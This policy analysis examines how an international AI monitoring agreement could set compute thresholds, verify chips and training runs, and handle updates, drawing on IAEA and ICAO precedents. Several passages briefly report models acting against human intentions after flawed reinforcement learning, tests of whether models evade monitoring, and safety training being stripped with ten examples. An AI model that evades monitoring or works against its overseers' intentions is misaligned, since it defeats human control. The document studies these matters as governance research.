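The special terms mainly limit which places or material the IAEA may inspect. Much of the procedure still comes from standard texts. The voluntary offers use INFCIRC/153, India's agreement uses INFCIRC/66, and the Saudi agreement uses the AP's notice periods. Even governments with strong bargaining positions found it easier to adapt an existing inspection system than to write a new one.

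But narrower coverage makes it harder for the Agency to draw conclusions about a whole country. A submarine arrangement would have the smallest effect, at least in Australia, because it would remove a known amount of material from coverage while the Additional Protocol still applied elsewhere.

Each of these states had leverage from outside the safeguards system. The nuclear-weapon states had their status under the NPT, India and Saudi Arabia had markets that suppliers wanted, and Australia and Brazil had military plans that the NPT permits. The United States also backed India, Australia and Saudi Arabia. A small state that disliked one clause of the AP had no comparable leverage or backer.

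## What would an AI monitoring agreement have to specify?

An AI monitoring agreement would have to specify what inspectors monitor, the threshold at which duties begin, what states declare and where inspectors may go. It would also need terms on secrets, private companies, findings and disputes. Governments have not negotiated such a text, but researchers have drafted one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears such an AI would cause human extinction.

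Their draft combines a ban with inspections, but a body that only monitored AI would need many of the same clauses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an earlier, milder plan. Belfield's International AI Agency would check how well each government regulated its own AI companies, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

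### What to monitor, and from what size

Both plans start from computing power. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips, and the total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would monitor chips, data centres, training runs and research into better training methods. They would also ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

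Proposals and existing laws use very different thresholds. The table shows how each would treat a new training run the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 and trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Union's figures come from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | A new run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | Above the threshold |
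| 10²³ | EU guidelines: a sign that a model is general-purpose | Probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: prohibition | Prohibited |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | No presumption |
| 10²⁶ | Belfield: extra scrutiny | No extra scrutiny |

The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest. Belfield wanted to cover only the few largest training runs, while Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

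The limit of 16 chips works better for the prohibition than for the monitoring rule. If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, about half its rated speed, 16 of them need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²². Someone could therefore use a cluster too small to need inspection for a run that needs approval.

Finished models are harder to monitor than training runs because anyone can copy them. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run many of them on ordinary computers. Researchers have removed a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. No threshold based on training compute would catch a change that small, so an agreement could cover the training of new models much more easily than the use of those already public.

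### Declarations, access and secrets

Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before a large training run. They would also report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers. Advance notice matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone may have stolen it.

Scher and colleagues would require reports too, but they don't think an agreement can rely on states to volunteer their existing chips. They expect the United States and China each to assume the other is hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore search for chips using sales records, electricity use and informants, and inspectors could demand to visit suspicious sites.

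Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored sites. For training runs between the two thresholds, they would also check that the developer used only approved methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done prohibited research. This is much more intrusive than a routine nuclear inspection at agreed strategic points.

A company's training methods and data are among its most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information. Belfield describes a less intrusive technique, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

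### Companies and disputes

An agreement between states would have to cover private companies, which train most of the leading models. Belfield proposes that each government regulate its own companies and that the agency check the government's work, much as the IAEA verifies a state's accounts. He thought that the rules could focus on the five to ten biggest developers, and that a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a large training run. The agreement would still need to specify which government is responsible when an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf.

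An agreement must also define what counts as a violation and who decides whether one has occurred. An AI body might want a power like the IAEA Board's to act when inspectors cannot rule out a violation, since it could be hard to prove that a secret training run took place.

Scher and colleagues propose that an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, govern the agreement while a technical body coordinates verification. Members could respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and in serious cases by disrupting the offending project themselves. A small council could react more quickly. But either founder might block a finding against itself, and other states would have little reason to trust the council's judgement in a dispute with a founder.

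### Which verification methods are ready?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret data centres or training runs. The table groups them by how ready they are. The ratings are judgements based mainly on the paper's evidence.

| Method | How it works | Ready for a treaty text? | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
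| Satellite and infrared images | Reveal large buildings, cooling equipment and waste heat | Yes; the IAEA already uses satellite images | Build underground or release the heat into a lake |
| Customs and financial records | Show unusual purchases of chips | Yes | Use shell companies or older chips |
| Whistleblowers | Insiders report violations | Yes | Keep the project small and isolate its staff |
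| Energy monitoring | Converts electricity use into an estimate of computing | Only for large violations | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers | Inspectors count chips, read documents and interview staff | Yes for counting chips; less so for checking what they compute | Hide the site or disguise the work |
| Chip location tracking and automatic reporting | The chip reveals where it is or what it is doing | No, still research | Tamper with the chip or refuse software updates |

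A state could accept chip counts and site visits in a treaty today. Inspectors would have more trouble telling whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one. Wasil and colleagues think this would probably require chips that keep activity logs. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks too immature to replace physical access. A treaty could still provide for remote checks in advance, as the Model Additional Protocol did with wide-area environmental sampling.

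### AI has no kilogram

Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium in kilograms in any country, and the IAEA has a figure for roughly how much a bomb requires. AI has no agreed unit of measurement, and no agreed amount that counts as dangerous.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the unit for comparing their models. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

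According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's newest models have log-perplexity scores below 0.8, compared with roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5. The scores are logarithms, since perplexity itself can't be lower than 1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to promise not to exceed common limits until they could understand and monitor their models better.

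OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman were proposing promises between companies, but a treaty between states would also need a unit.

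### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The main one is that loss does not measure reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

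| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three Claude models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at the same perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If that held everywhere, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure it would hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap made reinforcement learning one of the few ways left to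 improve them.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives an extreme example in Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the company's training code and data. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was cheating. Monitoring this unit could therefore require access to each company's most valuable secrets, even though it seems to require only one number.

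Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies' loss curves can't be compared directly either, because each company measures its models on its own data and in its own units. This is probably the easiest problem to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily, although it would have to keep the test secret so companies couldn't train on it. A shared test would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

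The two sides disagree less than this list of objections suggests. Pachocki himself named progress outside pretraining and comparison between companies as difficulties, and he always meant perplexity to be used with other measurements. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside the companies. These additions would give a fuller picture than loss, but governments would have more to argue about, and a capability score is available only after the model has been trained.

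### Counting chips instead

Supporters of compute limits can reply that at least hardware can be counted. Leading models need thousands of expensive chips, and Belfield found that many of the steps in making them are each carried out by only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment on international control lists has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A limit on total training compute would also cover reinforcement learning, which runs on the same chips.

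The count would miss smuggled chips. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At 2025 prices that is roughly 5,000 H100s, which at the speed assumed earlier could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days. The count would also show only a state's capacity to train models, much as a count of enrichment machines shows capacity and not how much uranium they have produced.

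Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they make any fixed threshold out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start. To keep the same limit on ability, the prohibition would have to begin at about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to where monitoring begins in their proposal. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years.

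Belfield expected the 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time so that it would still cover only a few systems. Raising it now looks like a mistake for an agreement meant to limit dangerous abilities. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so even the original threshold would have missed them.

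Loss tracks efficiency gains in pretraining better than compute does, because when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain models, loss falls even if compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. An agreement could use both, with a compute limit to cover reinforcement learning and a loss limit to catch more efficient pretraining. But neither limit would catch more efficient reinforcement learning, so the agreement would still need some test of what finished models can do.

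Scher and colleagues would instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so interviews and whistleblowers might reveal violations. They admit that such restrictions are usually a bad idea. Many governments would probably also find them harder to accept than data centre inspections.

Without restrictions on research, companies could keep discovering better methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that left the agreement could then catch up very quickly, and that thieves could pass the unused methods to others. Inspectors could therefore find every chip in place and still have little warning before a state or company moved ahead. Larsen and colleagues favour a perplexity limit anyway, because even a temporary delay would give people more time to prepare.

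## Should an AI body offer fixed terms or negotiate with each state?

An AI body could set its monitoring terms in at least four ways:

1. One fixed agreement. Every state signs the same text, which has no blanks except the state's name.
2. A fixed core with choices tied to objective criteria. Inspectors' basic rights are the same everywhere, but measurable facts, such as how many AI chips a country has, decide which procedures apply. The IAEA's small quantities protocol (SQP) works this way.
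3. Monitoring rules inside the founding treaty. A state accepts them by joining, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
4. Separate negotiation. The body agrees terms with each state in turn. It could add a clause that extends any concession to every other state, which trade lawyers call a most-favoured-nation clause.

Published work supports some steps in the argument. Belfield argues that access to chips could persuade states to accept monitoring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from five security agreements that AI may need institutions that can adapt quickly. The division into four designs and the judgements below about how each would work for AI are inferences from the nuclear and aviation precedents.

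### Civil aviation's standard memorandum

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flights, audits its members under a standard agreement. It started in 1996 with voluntary assessments and gave the full report only to the state concerned. The assessors found so many deficiencies that in 1998 the members approved regular, mandatory audits of every state. Each audit still needed the state's consent, so the members urged every government to sign a memorandum of understanding.

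The version in ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) has 31 paragraphs and blanks for the state's name. The state agrees to open its aviation offices, files and restricted airport areas to the auditors, and to propose corrections within 45 days of receiving their findings. ICAO pays for the auditors' travel to the country, and the state pays for their transport within it. One of the state's few choices is whether the audit takes place in English, French or Spanish.

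Although the terms are the same for every state, the amount of monitoring varies from state to state. ICAO draws up a risk profile of each state from indicators such as past audit results, air traffic and progress in correcting faults, and uses it to decide what to audit next. Anyone can count many of these indicators, such as flights and accidents, so they are less open to Russia's complaint that some of the IAEA's factors depend on its staff's opinion. However, ICAO's list of indicators is not exhaustive.

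If a state does not sign, ICAO reports it to its governing Council and informs all the other members. According to ICAO (2004), the audits began in March 1999 and had covered 171 states by October 2001 and 181 by July 2004. Auditors had not reached another seven, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, mainly for security reasons. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audits or related activities in 187 states, or 97 per cent of its members.

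States can sign an agreement and still delay audits. ICAO (2025) reports that it carried out 97 safety activities between 2022 and 2024 and postponed ten at states' request. In its separate programme of security audits, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent. Many asked too late for ICAO to arrange a visit elsewhere. The memorandum allows late changes only for a compelling reason, but negotiation is the only way it provides to settle a dispute.

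Delay would do more harm in AI. ICAO normally gives 120 days' notice, and a developer could finish a large training run or move its chips in that time.

Aviation was also an easier case because ICAO's members already had safety duties under the 1944 Chicago Convention, and ICAO's auditors examine government regulators, not airlines. The memorandum is therefore a closer precedent for the agency Belfield proposes, which would also check regulators, than for the inspectors Scher and colleagues want inside data centres.

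### The case for fixed terms

ICAO's first five years are the best evidence that states can accept fixed terms quickly. A new AI body would have a small staff, and it would need fewer people to explain one text to a hundred governments than to negotiate a separate text with each.

But the aviation memorandum takes effect when an "appropriate authority" signs it, and has no ratification clause. An AI agreement that let inspectors into private data centres would need new legislation in many countries, and that is the stage where Additional Protocols were delayed most. A fixed text would save time mainly before signature and would do little to shorten that later stage.

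Fixed terms also matter to competitors. An AI company might accept inspections if it knew its foreign rivals faced the same ones. It would be much less willing if a rival's government had negotiated an exemption for training code. West Germany and Japan had the same worry about unequal treatment of their nuclear industries. If every state signs one public text, each can at least see that the others have the same legal duties.

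The IAEA's experience suggests this reassurance is incomplete, because the details that matter most to a plant's operator are in confidential attachments. An AI body could partly fix this by publishing a simple measure for each country, such as inspection days per thousand chips. ICAO goes further by giving all its members the results of each audit.

The third advantage is that fixed terms help the body's staff resist pressure. A powerful government might press them to give an ally lenient terms, or threaten to withhold chips from a small country unless it accepted unusually intrusive ones. Staff who have no authority to change the text can refuse both requests. Without fixed terms, two governments can negotiate narrower terms between themselves and then ask the body to carry them out, as the United States and Saudi Arabia did with the IAEA in their safeguards agreement.

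Fixed terms do not remove this pressure entirely, since powerful states can apply it during drafting. But drafting happens once, with many governments watching. That seems better than negotiating privately with each new member, particularly for states with little bargaining power.

### The case for negotiation

The strongest reason to negotiate is that a few countries could make the system pointless by staying out. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run might take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Almost no company could afford such a data centre. If the few governments that host them refuse the standard terms, agreements with a hundred other countries will cover very little of the largest-scale training.

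The United States and Russia negotiated their nuclear arms treaties with each other, so they could adjust the terms to suit themselves. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the first START treaty let each side keep inspectors at certain missile plants around the clock. The later New START replaced this with periodic inspections and data exchanges, possibly because permanent monitoring was expensive and the two sides trusted each other more. A worldwide standard text would have been harder to change. But tailored terms did not prevent Russia from halting inspections in August 2022 and suspending its participation the following February. The treaty's joint commission decided by consensus, so it could not overrule Russia.

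Supporters of fixed terms can answer that leading states need influence over the shared text, not a separate text of their own. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to Wasil and colleagues, but most of those countries still have the standard agreement. An AI body could likewise give the states with the most computing power a larger role in drafting and voting.

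An AI body might also have some leverage. Belfield's plan to restrict advanced chips to certified countries would give most governments a strong reason to accept fixed terms. It would work less well on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or on China, which makes some of its own. Because these two countries' consent matters most, they would probably have to negotiate the first text with each other, whatever the body then offered other governments. Those governments could reasonably complain that they had no say in the text.

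A common text with a good procedure for updating it would suit changing technology better than separate negotiations, as long as states agreed to the procedure in advance. Negotiators could put the latest measure of capability into each new agreement, but the agreements would then differ by year of signature, and the body would have to reopen the older ones one by one.

### Two invented states

For example, suppose an AI agreement covers any site with enough chips to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier, 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one Nvidia H100 chip performs about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The limit is therefore 10²⁵ ÷ (3.9 × 10²¹), or about 2,600 chips.

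Corland has three frontier laboratories and 40 sites above the limit, one of them on a military base. Pelagia has no frontier laboratory or large data centre, and its biggest computer is a university cluster of 300 H100s.

| Design | Corland | Pelagia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | Must accept monitoring at all 40 sites, including the base, or refuse to sign | Needs the same laws and reporting system as Corland, with no sites to monitor |
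| Fixed core with criteria | Full procedures, because it has sites above the limit | Declares its chips and updates the list each year; inspectors can check but make no routine visits |
| Rules in the founding treaty | Accepts the rules by joining, but could stay out | Accepts the rules by joining |
| Separate negotiation | Can bargain to exclude the base and protect its training code | Has little to bargain with, and may wait while the staff deal with Corland |
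| Separate negotiation with an extension clause | Can still bargain, but each concession costs the body more | Receives Corland's exclusions, which are of no use to it |

A fixed core with criteria for the short version suits this pair best. It spares Pelagia most of the paperwork without treating it as a special case, and a new data centre would automatically bring Pelagia under the full procedures. The short version must keep the chip declaration and the right to inspect. The original SQP suspended the nuclear equivalents of both, which left the IAEA unable to check whether a state still qualified.

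The military base is harder to handle because, even if an exclusion for military sites were worded the same for every state, Corland would decide which of its sites were military. One compromise is to cap the number of chips a state may keep at excluded sites and check the total against purchase records. Corland might still refuse, whatever the design.

An extension clause gives states less reason to delay signing, because a state that signs early automatically gets whatever a later one obtains. But concessions accumulate. If Corland wins its military exclusion and a third country then wins an exemption for training code, every signatory would have both. After enough negotiations, each state would have the loosest version of every clause. The body could require a state that takes a concession to accept the conditions that came with it, such as resident inspectors at the remaining sites, but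 it would then spend much of its time arguing about which conditions belonged to which concession.

### Lowering the threshold

Now suppose better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, and the body wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would fall to about 260 chips, and the number of monitored sites in Corland would rise from 40 to, say, 200. Pelagia's university cluster, which could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, would come under full monitoring for the first time.

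| Design | Who must consent if there is no update clause | Who must consent if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | The body and every state | The body's board |
| Fixed core with criteria | The body and every state | The body's board; Pelagia changes category without signing anything |
| Rules in the founding treaty | As many states as the treaty requires for an amendment | The board or the members, under an easier procedure for technical annexes |
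| Separate negotiation | The body and every state, each of which can ask for something in return | The board, but only for states that agreed to the clause |

A most-favoured-nation clause doesn't help here, because it extends looser terms to other states but not stricter ones. If Pelagia accepted the lower threshold, Corland would have no duty to accept it too.

Even a modest amendment to a founding treaty can take many years. In October 2016 ICAO's members signed two protocols to enlarge its Council from 36 states to 40 and its technical commission from 19 members to 21. The protocols needed 128 ratifications, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026). Ecuador supplied the last on 12 June 2026, nine years and eight months after signature, according to ATCNews' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). An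 AI treaty should therefore put its threshold where it can be changed without ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes to its annexes.

Bilateral agreements without an update clause could take longer still. At the rates at which the IAEA replaced the old SQP, no more than about 4.4 states a year on average and about 5.3 recently, 100 AI agreements would take:

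- at 4.4 a year, 100 ÷ 4.4 = 22.7 years;
- at 5.3 a year, 100 ÷ 5.3 = 18.9 years.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Most states with a small quantities protocol (SQP) had almost nothing to inspect and no reason to hurry, while governments worried about AI might act within months. They might also resist harder, since a lower threshold would affect valuable companies.

The pace of acceptance is more worrying when compared with technical progress. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 2.1 years of progress. In that time, at 4.4 states a year, about nine of the 100 states would have accepted the cut. The other 91 would still have the original threshold, and the body would already need another cut.

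The update's effect also depends on which states sign it, which a count of states doesn't show. If Corland is among the first nine, the body covers most of the computing power that matters, but if every state like Pelagia signs and Corland doesn't, the update achieves very little.

ICAO avoids part of this problem by keeping its audit questions outside the memorandum, so its staff can revise them without any government having to sign anything new. They do this periodically, most recently in 2024, and ICAO's *Overview of the USOAP CMA* acknowledges that a revision can raise or lower every state's score. However, the questions test standards that come from the Chicago Convention and its annexes, and a state that departs from a standard is supposed to notify ICAO of the difference. An AI body could also let states depart from its standards by giving notice, but Corland could then give notice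 that it was keeping the old threshold. Weaker states may be unable even to give notice. In 2004, ICAO found that 35 of the 36 states having the most trouble correcting their faults had no system for reporting differences.

The alternative is to let a board make updates that bind every member, as the IAEA Board can when it changes the lists in the Additional Protocol. Much then depends on the board's voting rule. Consensus protects every member but lets one state block a change. Wasil and colleagues cite accusations that Russia has done this in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. Under a simple majority, 51 states like Pelagia could impose 160 new inspection sites on Corland, which would probably foresee this and decline to join.

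A double majority might be acceptable to both. Lowering the threshold would require votes from most members, and those members would together have to hold most of the monitored chips. Corland could block a change alone if it had 55 per cent of the chips, but would need at least one ally if it had 45 per cent. The agreement could also limit each cut to a factor of ten and allow no more than one every two years. Governments would then know in advance how quickly the threshold could fall, although algorithms might improve faster than the limit allowed.

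### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the US are talking about AI but are still far from a monitoring agreement. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). The Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

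President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

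As reported, none of these commitments sets a threshold, requires a declaration or lets a foreign inspector into a data centre. The promise about military decisions would also be among the hardest to verify, because an inspector can't tell who orders a strike by counting chips.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn general goals into specific claims that each could check. They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and find that some methods are more mature than others. They think practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing, as well as work with officials and companies.

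Any first monitoring agreement between the United States and China would probably be negotiated, and closer to New START than to INFCIRC/153. Other countries could later sign the same terms if the agreement assigned duties to any state with more than a certain number of chips. But if it listed particular American and Chinese data centres, the AI body would have to negotiate a new text with the third state.
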